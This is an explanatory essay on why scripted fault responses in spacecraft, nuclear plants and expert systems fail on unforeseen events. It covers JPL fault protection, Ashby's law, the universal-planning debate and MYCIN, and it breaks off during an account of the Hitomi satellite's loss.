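# Scripted responses in safety-critical systems: why they fail on unforeseen events, and what on-board reasoning adds

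## What a scripted response is and how it works

A scripted response is an action, or a fixed sequence of actions, that engineers choose when designing a machine and that the machine starts by itself when a stated condition holds. Examples include a relay that opens a breaker on an overloaded power line, a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a reading passes its limit, and software that turns a spacecraft's solar arrays to the Sun after a fault. Nobody has to approve the action at the time. This matters when a radio signal takes an hour to reach the machine, or when the damage may be complete within a second. However, the engineers have to choose the response before the event, based on what they think could go wrong. The alternative is on-board reasoning, where the system works out a diagnosis or a plan during operation instead of looking up a stored response.

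Spacecraft show most clearly how scripted responses work, because no mechanic can reach a spacecraft in flight. Their engineers call the whole arrangement fault protection or fault management. A draft NASA handbook (2012) distinguishes a failure, the unacceptable performance of a function, from a fault, the physical or logical cause of the failure. Sensors detect the effects of failures, but the fault has to be inferred, and a scripted response mostly skips that inference.

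### From measurement to response

A scripted response starts with a measurement, such as a voltage, a tank pressure, or the time since the last command from Earth. A monitor, which may be software or a circuit, compares the measurement with a limit. One reading beyond the limit is often not enough to trigger the response. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the usual safeguard at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a counter that makes the monitor wait until the limit has been exceeded several times in a row. This requirement, called the monitor's persistence, screens out momentary spikes, allows for hardware that needs time to start up, and can leave time for another monitor to catch the fault first.

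Once a fault has lasted for the required persistence period, the monitor requests a response. The design separates detection from action, and many monitors can share one response. Benowitz (2014), in *The Curiosity Mars Rover's Fault Protection Engine*, counts over 1,000 monitors and only 39 responses in that rover's flight software. Muirhead's diagram of the same mission's fault protection shows the responses in layers. A device may correct itself in its own firmware, a subsystem may respond locally, and a fault declared at system level triggers a response that depends on the spacecraft's current mode.

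With that many responses on board, designers need an order of importance. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a statement of the laboratory's design practice, puts critical functions first, then performance and consumables such as propellant, then avoiding needless interruptions, and last the convenience of the ground team that has to resolve the fault. Where possible, a response goes through its steps from mild to severe. During a critical event such as orbit insertion, the order changes and finishing the event comes before the safety of the spacecraft, because a probe that shuts itself down partway through its only braking burn will fly past the planet.

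The chain ends in a safe state, in which the system should come to no further harm while it waits for help. JPL wants that state to last at least two weeks, and leaves the diagnosis to people. In February 2015, for example, Curiosity had a brief short circuit while moving sample material between devices on its arm. The rover stopped the arm as programmed, and according to *Testing to diagnose power event in Mars rover* (2015), the engineers expected to keep the rover parked for several days of analysis.

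### A worked rule

The rule below protects an instrument from excessive voltage on the bus, the power line that the spacecraft's equipment shares. Shedding a load means disconnecting a piece of equipment from that line. The numbers are invented.

```
at start:  count = 0,  trips = 0

every second:
    v = reading of bus voltage sensor

    if v > 34.0 volts:   count = count + 1
    otherwise:           count = 0

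    if count = 3:
        count = 0
        trips = trips + 1
        if trips = 1:
            shed load: instrument
        otherwise:
            enter safe mode
            disable this rule
```

Suppose the voltage readings are 34.6, 33.8, 34.5, 34.9 and 35.2. The first is too high, but the second is normal and resets the count, so the instrument stays on until the fifth. If the voltage stays high for three more readings, or returns to normal and rises again a month later, the spacecraft enters safe mode. The last line switches the response off after its final action, as Morgan reports nearly all JPL responses do, so that a false alarm cannot cause an endless loop.

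Waiting for three readings delays the disconnection until at least two seconds after the first high reading. Designers weigh that delay against what NASA calls the time to criticality, which is how long the effects of a failure take to irrevocably compromise an objective. If the instrument burns out in half a second, the rule disconnects it too late.

The rule also depends on several conditions it doesn't state, one of which is that the sensor is accurate. Persistence filters out noise, but a stuck sensor can give the same wrong reading three times and cause a false trip, a response that starts when the fault it was written for is absent. For severe responses, such as an irreversible hardware swap, JPL therefore calls for independent detections to coincide before the response starts.

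The limit that triggers a scripted response also has to be set correctly. The Cassini spacecraft went into safe mode in January 1999, on its way to Saturn, because an attitude-control parameter in its software was too sensitive. Morgan (2011) lists the incident in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* and comments that only flight experience can reveal such a problem.

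The rule also depends on the spacecraft's configuration. It makes sense if the instrument is switched on and disconnecting it leaves the rest of the spacecraft no worse off. On some power systems, disconnecting the instrument protects it but raises the bus voltage a little further, which is bad for everything still connected.

Only one response should run at a time. At JPL this is an explicit design assumption. According to Morgan, JPL assumes that only one fault occurs at a time, that the next comes no sooner than the end of the response to the first, and that any further detections in between are symptoms of the original fault. The assumption keeps the design simple and its behaviour predictable, but the software will treat a real second fault during the response as a symptom of the first.

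An event is foreseen if the designers wrote a response for it and the assumptions of that response hold. An event, or a combination of events, is unforeseen if the designers wrote no response for it or if it breaks the assumptions of the response that starts. An overvoltage is among the most foreseeable faults, but one that occurs during another response can be unforeseen in this sense.

### How designers decide what to write rules for

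Many conceivable faults have no scripted response. JPL puts a response on board only if ground controllers cannot practically handle the fault or if it needs a response within two weeks. JPL does not require protection against sabotage, operator mistakes or, usually, design errors, citing simplicity.

For the faults that remain, engineers rely on two complementary methods. In the first, failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst lists the ways each part can fail and traces the effects of each failure on the subsystem and then the whole system. For example, one row of the analysis table might describe a voltage regulator that sticks at full output, which raises the bus to 36 volts and overheats an instrument. The row would also give the means of detection (the bus monitor) and the response (shed the instrument). If the analysis also ranks failures by severity and likelihood, it is called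 failure modes, effects and criticality analysis. NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2024) lists a functional version, which starts from functions instead of parts, among the evidence the agency needs at design reviews for crewed spacecraft.

A fault tree works backwards from a consequence to its causes. The analyst puts an unwanted outcome at the top, say "overvoltage destroys the instrument", and works out what would have to be true for it to happen. In this case the bus voltage must be too high and the instrument must stay connected, so an AND gate joins the two conditions. Each condition has alternative causes, joined by an OR gate. The instrument might stay connected because the sensor reads low, because the switch has welded shut, or because somebody disabled the rule that disconnects it. If the chance of an overvoltage during the mission is 1 in 100 and the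 chance that disconnection fails is 1 in 50, the chance of losing the instrument this way is their product, 1 in 5,000. Multiplying them is valid only if the two events are independent. If the regulator and the sensor share a faulty voltage reference, that one defect could both raise the voltage and hide the rise, and the true chance of loss would be much higher.

NASA recommends reducing the long list of faults from the tables and trees to a smaller set of symptoms, rather than writing one requirement per fault. It also recommends a "safety net" for situations that the analysis missed. The safety net is designed to protect the functions that must survive, such as power and pointing, whatever threatens them.

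An expert system also consists of if-then rules, but they need not lead straight from a condition to an action, as they do in a scripted response. A general program called an inference engine compares the rules with a store of known facts, and a rule that matches can add a new fact, which may satisfy another rule. One rule might mark the regulator as suspect when voltage is high and solar-array current is normal; another might call for a switch to the spare when the regulator is suspect and the spare is healthy. Such a chain can reach a conclusion that no single author wrote down as a case, although people wrote every rule in it in advance.

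### Safe mode and the minimal risk condition

Safe mode is a spacecraft's general-purpose fallback. According to Morgan, it typically switches off all non-essential equipment, turns the spacecraft to an orientation that keeps its temperature safe, cancels the command sequence in progress, and sets up a slow radio link through an antenna that does not need precise pointing. On a solar-powered craft, the arrays face the Sun. NASA recommends safe mode as the default when the system detects a failure that no specific response covers.

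Safe mode is so widely useful because it does not depend on a diagnosis. Morgan lists six entries into safe mode on Cassini up to November 2010. Two of them happened because a command sequence left something out, a telemetry mode in one case and a pointing vector in the other. The spacecraft still reached a stable state, even though JPL's practice does not require designers to cover operator errors like these.

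The Cassini spacecraft has a scripted response to a loss of commands. A timer counts down several days and restarts each time a command arrives from Earth. If it reaches zero, the spacecraft enters safe mode and waits 15 hours for the operators to get through. It then starts swapping radio units, with pauses of five to seven hours between steps. After nearly six days, it switches to its other main computer and starts again. The procedure works through the available configurations until one of them receives a command, without identifying the broken part.

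For automated vehicles, the counterpart of a spacecraft's safe mode is the minimal risk condition, a safe state in which the vehicle is usually stopped in its lane or at the roadside. The vehicle tries to reach this state when the automation cannot continue the trip, for example because a sensor has failed or the software cannot interpret the scene. NASA draws a similar parallel for planetary rovers, which can gain time by stopping, much as a spacecraft does by coasting in safe mode. Unlike a rover on Mars, a stopped car is an obstacle to traffic, so how safe it is depends on where it stopped and who else is using the road.

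In some situations, a spacecraft has no safe state to wait in. A descending lander cannot pause, and NASA puts the time before a fault becomes critical during descent at seconds to milliseconds. The lander must instead rely on spare parts and very fast switching to them.

### What scripts do well

The most obvious advantage of a scripted response is speed. Morgan gives the example of Cassini, whose signals took more than an hour to reach Earth. If a valve failed to close after a pressurisation, the tank could reach a catastrophic pressure before the first warning arrived, so some responses had to be on board.

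Scripted responses also need very little computing. The worked rule takes three comparisons and two counters. Cassini's response to a power loss can't rely on the main computer to start it, because that computer may have lost power too. Instead, the power subsystem isolates the generators, sheds the non-essential loads, restores the voltage and switches the essential equipment back on. The main computer then takes over and commands safe mode.

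A script produces the same action whenever the readings and internal state are the same, so engineers can rehearse it before launch. For Cassini's arrival at Saturn, they ran more than 3,000 automated tests of the core attitude-control fault logic, by NASA's count. *STEREO Fault Protection Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Cancro and Trela, 2009) describes a smaller campaign for STEREO, a pair of Sun-watching spacecraft, in which 31 planned tests grew with repetitions to 113 runs of four to eight hours each.

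Rehearsing a response does not guarantee that it will keep working, as the STEREO mission showed. In one test, a simulated fault in the on-board oscillator, the spacecraft's time source, left the spacecraft unresponsive. The team traced this to a software bug, fixed it and ran the test again successfully. But the test was not in the core set that they repeated for new software releases, so they did not run it again. The flaw reappeared in later releases and was noticed only because another group happened to reuse the old tests to check a simulator. NASA warns more generally that engineers tend to show that a response works under conditions where they expect it to work, and seldom look for conditions where it does not.

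### Three ways of failing

Scripted responses fail on unforeseen events in three distinct ways, and the remedies differ.

A scripted system can fail because it has no response for an event. In May 2005, one of Cassini's 192 solid-state power switches tripped and cut off an oscillator, and the ground team briefly lost contact. The spacecraft had no general response for tripped switches. The team later wrote software that checked one switch per second and, after three consecutive detections of a trip, took an action specific to the equipment on that switch. Safe mode covers many such gaps, but only if a monitor detects a symptom. NASA considers it nearly certain that even a moderately complex system has failure modes nobody has identified.

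In a **misreading**, a rule exists but a wrong reading of the event triggers it. Those same switches tripped because cosmic rays struck the circuit that measures the load, which then falsely indicated too much current. Disconnecting an overloaded line is the right response, but the line was not overloaded. Morgan counts 33 such trips by 2011. Mechanical switches can also give false readings. On one of the STEREO craft, a sensor indicated that the main antenna had not fully deployed, and the engineers found that the sensor was at fault by comparing the craft's motion with that of its twin. Cancro and Trela credit the second spacecraft with sparing them a long series of checks. On a single spacecraft, a rule tied to that sensor would have started a response to a stuck antenna even though the antenna had deployed.

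In a **wrong-state** failure, the reading is accurate and the rule is sound on its own, but the action does not suit the system's present condition. Cassini's designers had allowed two weeks for recovery from safe mode, which was reasonable during the cruise to Saturn. In orbit, the spacecraft needed three course corrections per loop, so a long wait in safe mode could take it off its planned path. The remedy was another script, which switched to the high-gain antenna one hour after safe mode began. This raised the downlink from 5 to 1,896 bits per second so that ground staff could finish their diagnosis sooner.

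## Theoretical arguments: why no list of responses is complete

Cassini's engineers fixed several of these failures by writing another script. Theorists in several fields have argued that a team that kept adding scripts would never cover every event, though their arguments differ in how much they prove.

### Counting combinations of faults

A machine with 100 components that can each fail in three ways has 300 possible single faults, few enough for engineers to go through one by one. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick closed or leak. Two components can be faulty together in 44,550 ways, because there are 4,950 pairs of components and nine combinations of failure modes for each pair. Three components can be faulty together in 4,365,900 ways. These figures ignore the order in which the faults occur, which can matter if one fault occurs during the response to another.

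No team can rehearse that many cases. At four hours per test, the length of the shortest STEREO runs, testing each pair once would take about 20 years without a break.

The count overstates the problem because most of the combinations are very unlikely. Suppose each component has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during the mission, and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one fault is then about 9.5%, of two or more about 0.5%, and of three or more about 0.015%. Handling only the 300 single faults therefore covers about 95% of the missions in which anything breaks. This is a fair defence of JPL's assumption that only one fault occurs at a time, but only if failures are independent. If a shared power line has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and disabling a dozen components, the chance of multiple faults triples to about 1.5%.

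Many combinations of problems also need no response of their own. If a heater breaks and an antenna sticks, the usual response to each may be enough. The number of responses a machine needs therefore depends on how many of its possible problems must be handled differently.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), describes regulation with a table in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell holds the resulting outcome. The regulator, which may be a person, an animal or a device, observes the disturbance and chooses a response.

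He starts with tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice, so that one response never gives the same result for two disturbances. His example has nine disturbances and three responses. To keep the outcome constant, the regulator has to change columns at every new row. After three rows it has used all the columns, and the fourth row must bring in a different outcome. Nine disturbances therefore produce at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes, however well the regulator chooses. If V stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the general rule is

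```
V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)
```

This is the law of requisite variety. Ashby stresses that it does not depend on experiment, because it concerns only the possible arrangements of a table, so no new device can overcome it. In his example, a press photographer needs a camera with at least twenty settings to get uniform negatives of twenty subjects that differ in distance and lighting.

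The condition on the columns matters a great deal here. In real machines, one response often has the same good result for many disturbances. Ashby covers this case too. If each outcome can appear k times in a column, the minimum falls by log k:

```
V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log k − V(responses)
```

Suppose the machine with 300 single faults has 39 responses, the number on the Curiosity rover. If no response works for more than one fault, at most 39 faults can end in the same safe outcome. If each response works for eight faults, 39 responses may be enough, since 8 × 39 is 312. The law doesn't specify k, the number of faults one response can handle, so engineers have to find it by studying their machine's faults.

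People often quote the law without this term, as the claim that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) reject that version in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website. They point to a bacterium that has only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements, but finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment. They still advise designers to give a system as much variety as possible, because the disturbances it might meet are unlimited.

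Ashby also shows that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel, which is arguably the more useful result for scripted systems. Telling 300 faults apart takes at least nine yes-or-no monitors, because eight can distinguish only 256 cases. If a stuck sensor and a real overvoltage produce the same readings, the system will give both the same response, however many responses it has stored, and it needs a better measurement to tell them apart.

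### Stored reactions against reasoning

In the late 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence had a similar argument about robots. A conventional planning program worked out a sequence of actions from a known starting point to a goal, and the plan could become useless as soon as something moved. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that a program construct a "universal plan" in advance, which fixes only the goal and prescribes a reaction for each anticipated situation. The robot checks its situation, carries out the prescribed reaction and checks again, so if somebody knocks over its work, it carries out the reaction prescribed for the new situation.

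Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, replied that such plans would be too large to store. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions, and he imagined storing it as a circuit of simple logic gates. With n yes-or-no sensors there are 2ⁿ situations. If the robot has *a* possible actions, each of which it either takes or doesn't take, the two numbers to compare are

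```
possible universal plans:       (2^a)^(2^n)
different circuits of g gates:  at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)
```

The 16 counts the types of two-input gate, and the other factor counts the ways to wire the gates to each other, to the sensors and to the actions. For every plan to have a circuit, there must be at least as many circuits as plans, so g must grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. For a single yes-or-no action, the formula gives about 31,000 gates for a typical plan with 20 sensors, 20 million with 30 sensors and 15 billion with 40. Curiosity has more than 1,000 monitors. If each is either on or off, they have about 10³⁰¹ combinations.

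Ginsberg also used Schoppers's example of a robot that stacks blocks while a baby wanders about and moves them. If the baby keeps taking the first block while the robot fetches the second, a person in the robot's place would eventually try something else, such as carrying both blocks together or locking the baby in the bathroom. The best choice depends on where the baby is and whose baby it is. Ginsberg saw no reason to expect a compact table to capture such decisions.

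He accepted that designers can plan responses for all the reasonably likely contingencies, and even for the "vaguely likely ones". For the rest, he thought a system must either plan again when something unexpected happens or remain limited by decisions its designers made beforehand.

Critics objected that Ginsberg's proof is about arbitrary functions. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, pointed out that the same reasoning would make vision impossible, since an arbitrary function of a million pixels also needs an astronomically large circuit. Real tasks have structure that a designer can exploit. Ginsberg had offered the problem of stacking nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! (362,880) situations. Chapman's program Blockhead used a central circuit of 152 gates to copy stacks from a set of 45 blocks, which has about 10⁵⁶ possible configurations.

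Blockhead could be so small because it ignored almost everything in the scene. It kept a few movable markers, for instance on the block to copy next and on the top of the new stack. To free a block, it moved whatever lay on top to the table, without recording what that was. The count of 152 gates excludes the visual system, which did much of the processing and in Chapman's version read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. Ginsberg had already complained that an earlier solution to the fruitcake problem relied on sensors built specially for it. Chapman's markers were more general, so the complaint applies less to Blockhead. Still, Chapman had to understand block stacking before he could decide what Blockhead could ignore. He admitted that Pengi, the larger program on which he modelled Blockhead, was blind to certain kinds of novel situation.

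Schoppers also defended stored reactions. In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), he described them as a cache, which uses storage to save time when the system has to act. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) objected that Ginsberg's estimate treats the sensors as independent, when many combinations of readings cannot occur. He reported that for N blocks, with about N^N situations, his own plans grew only as N³. For ten blocks, that means about ten billion situations but a plan size on the order of a thousand. The plans stayed small because they used rules with variables, such as "if any block is on the one you need, move it", instead of a separate rule for every block. Cassini's later script for tripped power switches was kept short in a similar way, by running the same check on one switch after another.

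Jonsson and Bäckström (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, judged that the exchange had not settled the question formally. They proved that for some planning problems, no universal plan can at once be small enough to store, give the next action quickly, and always reach the goal if the goal is reachable. "Small" and "quickly" here mean that the plan's size and the time to choose an action grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that the "polynomial hierarchy" does not collapse, which is a standard assumption in complexity theory and stronger than the assumption that P and NP differ.

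The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions. In the planning version, one kind of action sets a variable and another ticks off a condition that the setting satisfies. The goal is to tick off every condition, which is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. Any successful plan takes at most 8n³ + 2n steps, so following a small, fast and reliable universal plan to its end would solve the puzzle quickly. Complexity theorists think no method can do this for every such puzzle.

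The difficulty disappears if either the size or the time may exceed this limit. A complete table can be searched quickly but needs exponential space. A planner that works out the shortest route each time and outputs only the first step needs little space but may need exponential time.

The two sides ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) begins with a distinction that Ginsberg thought Chapman and Schoppers also accepted, between plans that specify an action for every situation and plans that store earlier results for only some. His objection applies to the first kind, but most scripted responses in engineering are of the second.

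### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Ginsberg assumed that the sensors provide enough information to determine the right action. If they do not, unlimited storage would not help. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the underlying difficulty the qualification problem. An action succeeds only under certain conditions, and nobody can list them all because somebody can always think of another. In a 1980 paper he gave the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other.

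The unstated conditions of the bus-voltage rule are an example of the same problem. An engineer can add a check for each condition, but each check has conditions too. For example, a second sensor can't reliably check the first if they share a faulty part.

McCarthy proposed a form of logic in which a program assumes that there are no unusual obstacles, and withdraws the assumption if it gets evidence of one. A scripted response rests on a similar assumption, but the machine can withdraw it only if the designers included a check for the particular obstacle.

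A system may have no way to represent a relevant fact. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) discusses one example, the expert system MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. MYCIN asked about symptoms and test results, matched the answers against its rules and recommended antibiotics. Its rules dealt with bacteria, tests, sites of infection and treatments, but included no concept of illness or death.

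When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the treatment ended. A physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. The rule matched the drug to the bacteria but did not account for how little time the patient had. The spacecraft rule that disconnects an instrument after it has burned out fails for much the same reason.

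MYCIN was safer when a bacterium was missing from its rules, because it returned "unrecognized response" and the physician at least knew to look elsewhere. It gave no such warning for cholera. McCarthy called expert systems "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually do not recognise their own limits.

McCarthy gave only one example and no count, so we cannot tell how often such errors occur. He also reported that MYCIN, used as intended, scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial diseases. Some specialists he asked about selling MYCIN would have accepted it if somebody kept its data up to date, while others thought it was far from usable outside experiments.

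### Estimating what is missing

A team cannot list the events it has failed to imagine, but it can use a record of past events to estimate roughly how often new types will occur. The usual method is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised during wartime codebreaking and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. Let N be the number of recorded events and N₁ the number of types recorded exactly once. The chance that the next event is of a new type is about N₁/N.

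Suppose a spacecraft team has recorded 200 anomalies, and 30 of them are of types seen only once. The estimated chance that the next anomaly will be of a new type is 30/200, or 15%. This is because 30 of the 200 anomalies have no match among the other 199, and the next anomaly should be about as likely to have no match in the log. At that rate, the next ten anomalies have roughly an 80% chance of including at least one new type.

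The method assumes that events are independent and that the system stays the same. If one solar storm causes 20 similar anomalies in a day, the log contains 20 entries for one event. These entries increase N but not N₁, so the estimate is too low. A software update, a new phase of the mission or an ageing part can also introduce new failures, and the old record gives no evidence of how likely they are.

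Successful repairs also raise the share of anomalies that are new. If engineers halve how often the known problems recur, anomalies become rarer overall, but new types occur as often as before, so their share rises from 15% to about 26%.

The estimate also depends on how people sort events into types. Sorting the false trips of Cassini's power switches by cause puts them all in one type, cosmic rays, but sorting them by switch could leave many as the only one of their type, since the spacecraft had far more switches than trips. For scripted responses, it makes sense to put two anomalies in one type if the same response would deal with both. Even then, the designers may have foreseen an anomaly that is new to the log, and the estimate doesn't measure how much harm that anomaly would do.

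### Responses that ignore the cause

These arguments are much weaker if a response does not have to match a specific cause. Safe mode needs no diagnosis, so the same response can cover many different faults, which in Ashby's terms means it has a very large k.

Nuclear plants adopted the same idea after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in one of the plant's two reactors stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A lamp in the control room indicated only that the control system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They also saw a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the cooling circuit's pressure, and concluded that the circuit was too full. They cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted.

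Emergency procedures at the time were mostly written for particular accidents. Operators had to work out what had happened and then follow the procedure for it, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong actions. After the accident, American plants introduced symptom-based procedures. In the version for Westinghouse reactors, operators watch six safety functions: keeping the chain reaction stopped, cooling the core, removing heat through the steam generators, protecting the reactor vessel, protecting the containment building, and keeping the right amount of coolant in the circuit. If any of these are in danger, operators restore the most urgent first, whether or not they know the cause. The plants also kept procedures for specific accidents, to use when operators can identify the accident.

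Engineers write these procedures in advance, as they do scripted responses, but people carry them out, so they are not scripted responses in the strict sense. They are also a good way to handle the large number of possible fault combinations. The machine with 100 components has more than four million combinations of up to three faults, but six functions may be enough to deal with the great majority of them.

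However, the operators still have to know the state of each function. At Three Mile Island, they misjudged how much coolant the reactor held. Steam in the reactor had pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level there was high while the core was losing coolant. A symptom-based procedure that used that level to measure the coolant would have led to the same mistake. The reforms therefore included better measurements, such as the margin between the water's temperature and its boiling point, which shows whether steam may be forming.

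The approach also needs a safe state that the system can reach, and a descending lander has none. Even a reachable state may turn out to be unsafe, as when a car stops in a traffic lane.

Restoring functions can also mean giving up the task. A spacecraft in safe mode survives but collects little or no science data. One response can cover hundreds of faults if the spacecraft only has to survive. If it has to complete an orbit insertion, fewer outcomes are acceptable, so the same faults require more varied responses.

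### Whether reasoning escapes the same limits

Ginsberg thought a system should work out its response during the event. He noticed that his own counting argument could undermine this view, because a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates. He thought planners could still work because people solve problems by figuring out what to do, but he called this argument delicate.

Ashby's law applies to a reasoner too. The reasoner can increase its variety by combining actions, since ten basic actions make 720 sequences of three different actions. But it has the same sensors as a script, so it cannot distinguish two faults that look identical unless it can run a test that separates them. MYCIN reasoned from its rules but missed the danger of cholera because nothing in those rules represented it. A diagnosis program that searches a model of a spacecraft will likewise miss any cause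 the model omits.

Time also limits planners. Jonsson and Bäckström's theorem covers any mechanism that is small and fast, and a planner with a short deadline has to be both, so it will miss some solutions that exist. Schoppers (1989), in *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, warned that a reaction found without advance planning might be "both too late and seriously wrong".

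A system that plans repeatedly can also loop without ever reaching its goal. Jonsson and Bäckström describe a planner that needs to carry out only one action, which would work whether a switch is on or off. In either case, the planner produces a valid plan that begins by flipping the switch. If the system carries out only the first step and then plans again, it flips the switch forever. Always choosing the shortest plan prevents this, but finding the shortest plan can take much longer than finding any valid plan.

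The theory shows that a list of responses for a complex machine will be incomplete, and gives good reasons to expect that a reasoner's model will be incomplete too. It doesn't show how often either gap causes harm. The probabilities in the 100-component example were invented, and with different ones the missing responses could matter every year or never. Accident reports and operating records can show how often spacecraft enter safe mode and what happens to them afterwards, and tests can show whether a reasoner does better than a script on the events that the script misses.

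## Accident investigations: spacecraft

Accident reports show how particular scripted responses failed, and sometimes which alternatives the designers considered and rejected. They cannot show how often such responses fail, because investigators write reports only after a failure. The official reports on two lost spacecraft are unusually detailed. Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray telescope, spun itself apart in orbit in March 2016. Lunar Trailblazer, a small NASA orbiter built to map water on the Moon, lost contact with Earth in February 2025, the day after launch, and ran out of power. In both cases, the spacecraft's own protective responses caused much of the damage.

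### How Hitomi began to turn

The satellite Hitomi had to determine its orientation to within a few thousandths of a degree. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), the investigation by Japan's space agency, JAXA, explains that the satellite relied on two kinds of instrument. Gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning. A star tracker, a camera that recognises patterns of stars, measured where it was pointing, but less often.

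A gyroscope has a small steady error, called its bias, so it reports a slight rotation even when the craft is still. Software that adds up the readings to work out the orientation adds up this error too. In JAXA's example, an error of 0.01 degrees per second grows to 0.1 degrees after ten seconds. Hitomi's software therefore estimated the bias by comparing the gyroscopes with the star tracker, and subtracted it:

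```
calculated rotation = gyroscope reading − estimated bias
```

A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining measurements of different quality, updated the estimate as star data arrived. A setting called the gain determined how far each new measurement moved the estimate. After every turn to a new target, Hitomi's filter restarted with a high gain so that the estimate would settle quickly and observations could begin sooner. This made the estimate jump much too high at first, but on earlier turns a steady supply of star data had soon brought it down.

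On 26 March, Hitomi's turn from the Crab Nebula to a distant galaxy ended at about 3:22 a.m. Japanese time. The Earth blocked the star tracker's view until about 4:00. At 4:10 the tracker locked on to some stars, the filter restarted and the bias estimate jumped. The tracker then lost its lock, probably because it could detect too few bright stars with its default settings, which the engineers planned to adjust later. Without star data, the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. The filter's designers had assumed that star data would keep coming after a restart.

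The satellite was almost still, so the gyroscopes read close to zero. When the software subtracted 21.7 degrees per hour, it calculated that the satellite was rotating at that rate in the opposite direction. To cancel this rotation, it changed the speed of the reaction wheels, heavy motor-driven wheels that turn a spacecraft one way when they speed up the other way. This set Hitomi turning once every 16 or 17 hours, and the wheels kept it at that rate because the software now calculated that it was at rest.

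By 4:14 the star tracker was working again and giving the correct orientation, but the software ignored any star measurement that differed from its own calculation by more than one degree. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the error takes less than three minutes to grow that large. The designers had added this rule because the tracker sometimes gave noisy readings and the gyroscopes were fairly accurate without it. They assumed that any large disagreement would be the tracker's fault. The software was still rejecting the tracker's correct data at the last contact, almost six hours later.

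Hitomi had a second star tracker, but the engineers were using only one that day because they had not finished adjusting the settings. Using two trackers, as planned, might not have helped, because if one became unavailable, the software would have stopped using both and relied on the gyroscopes. This design avoided small shifts in orientation during an observation.

### Why no alarm went off

At the last contact, the side of Hitomi that should have been within 30 degrees of the Sun's direction was about 123 degrees away from it. The satellite had an alarm for this, which would have started its safe mode, called safe hold. It also had a Sun sensor, but the alarm instead used a Sun angle that the software calculated from its estimate of the satellite's orientation. That estimate contained the error the alarm was meant to detect.

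The designers left out the sensor because it measured the Sun's direction properly only within 20 degrees, and normal observations could take the satellite up to 30 degrees away. An alarm based on the sensor might have sent a healthy satellite into safe hold and reduced the astronomers' observing time.

They also rejected two other triggers, one that would have started a response when the software had stopped using star data and another when the Sun was more than 41 degrees off. Instead, they relied on ground staff to watch a counter of unused star measurements. JAXA found that the project had not communicated this task well enough, and nobody acted on the counter.

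The 41-degree trigger would probably have worked in time. Even from the far edge of its permitted range, Hitomi would have turned past the limit in about three and a half hours, and it actually turned for almost six hours.

During those hours the satellite passed over ground stations in Spain and Australia three times. Its telemetry showed the wrong orientation, abnormal temperatures and, in daylight, low power. JAXA was using these passes to measure the satellite's distance and had decided not to monitor the telemetry during them.

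### How safe hold broke the satellite

Reaction wheels can store only a limited amount of angular momentum. Hitomi normally removed the excess with electromagnets that pushed against the Earth's magnetic field. The software needed the satellite's correct orientation to push in the right direction, so the electromagnets also stopped removing momentum properly. By the last contact the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds of momentum, close to their limit of 120. JAXA estimates that they passed the limit between 10:06 and 10:10, which triggered safe hold with the thrusters.

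Safe hold was a reasonable response to overloaded wheels. It would switch to spare gyroscopes and a spare control computer, slow any rotation and find the Sun with the Sun sensor, so it did not need the star tracker. The fault was in a table of numbers that determined how long the software fired each thruster.

The table of thruster settings had been wrong since 28 February. Around that date Hitomi extended a long boom, which changed how its mass was distributed, and the company supporting the operation calculated new settings. An operator had to copy numbers from one program to another and remove the minus signs from some of them. The operator had not done this job before, did not know to remove the signs and had no manual. A colleague was supposed to run a simulation, but the request did not make clear that the new settings needed checking, and nobody checked them. JAXA then ordered the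 upload without noticing that the check had been missed.

In JAXA's simplified example of the effect, thrusters 2 and 4 turn the satellite in the required direction, and thrusters 1 and 3 turn it the other way. Firing all four equally does not turn the satellite, so the software saves fuel by subtracting the lowest of the four firing times from all of them.

```
firing time for thruster:          1      2      3      4
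correct settings                   0    100      0    100
settings as uploaded               0   −100      0   −100
after subtracting the lowest     100      0    100      0
```

With the uploaded settings, the fuel-saving step converted two negative firing times into firings of the wrong pair of thrusters. A command to slow the spin could therefore speed it up. The same error affected all three axes, so the thrusters could push the satellite in only one direction around each.

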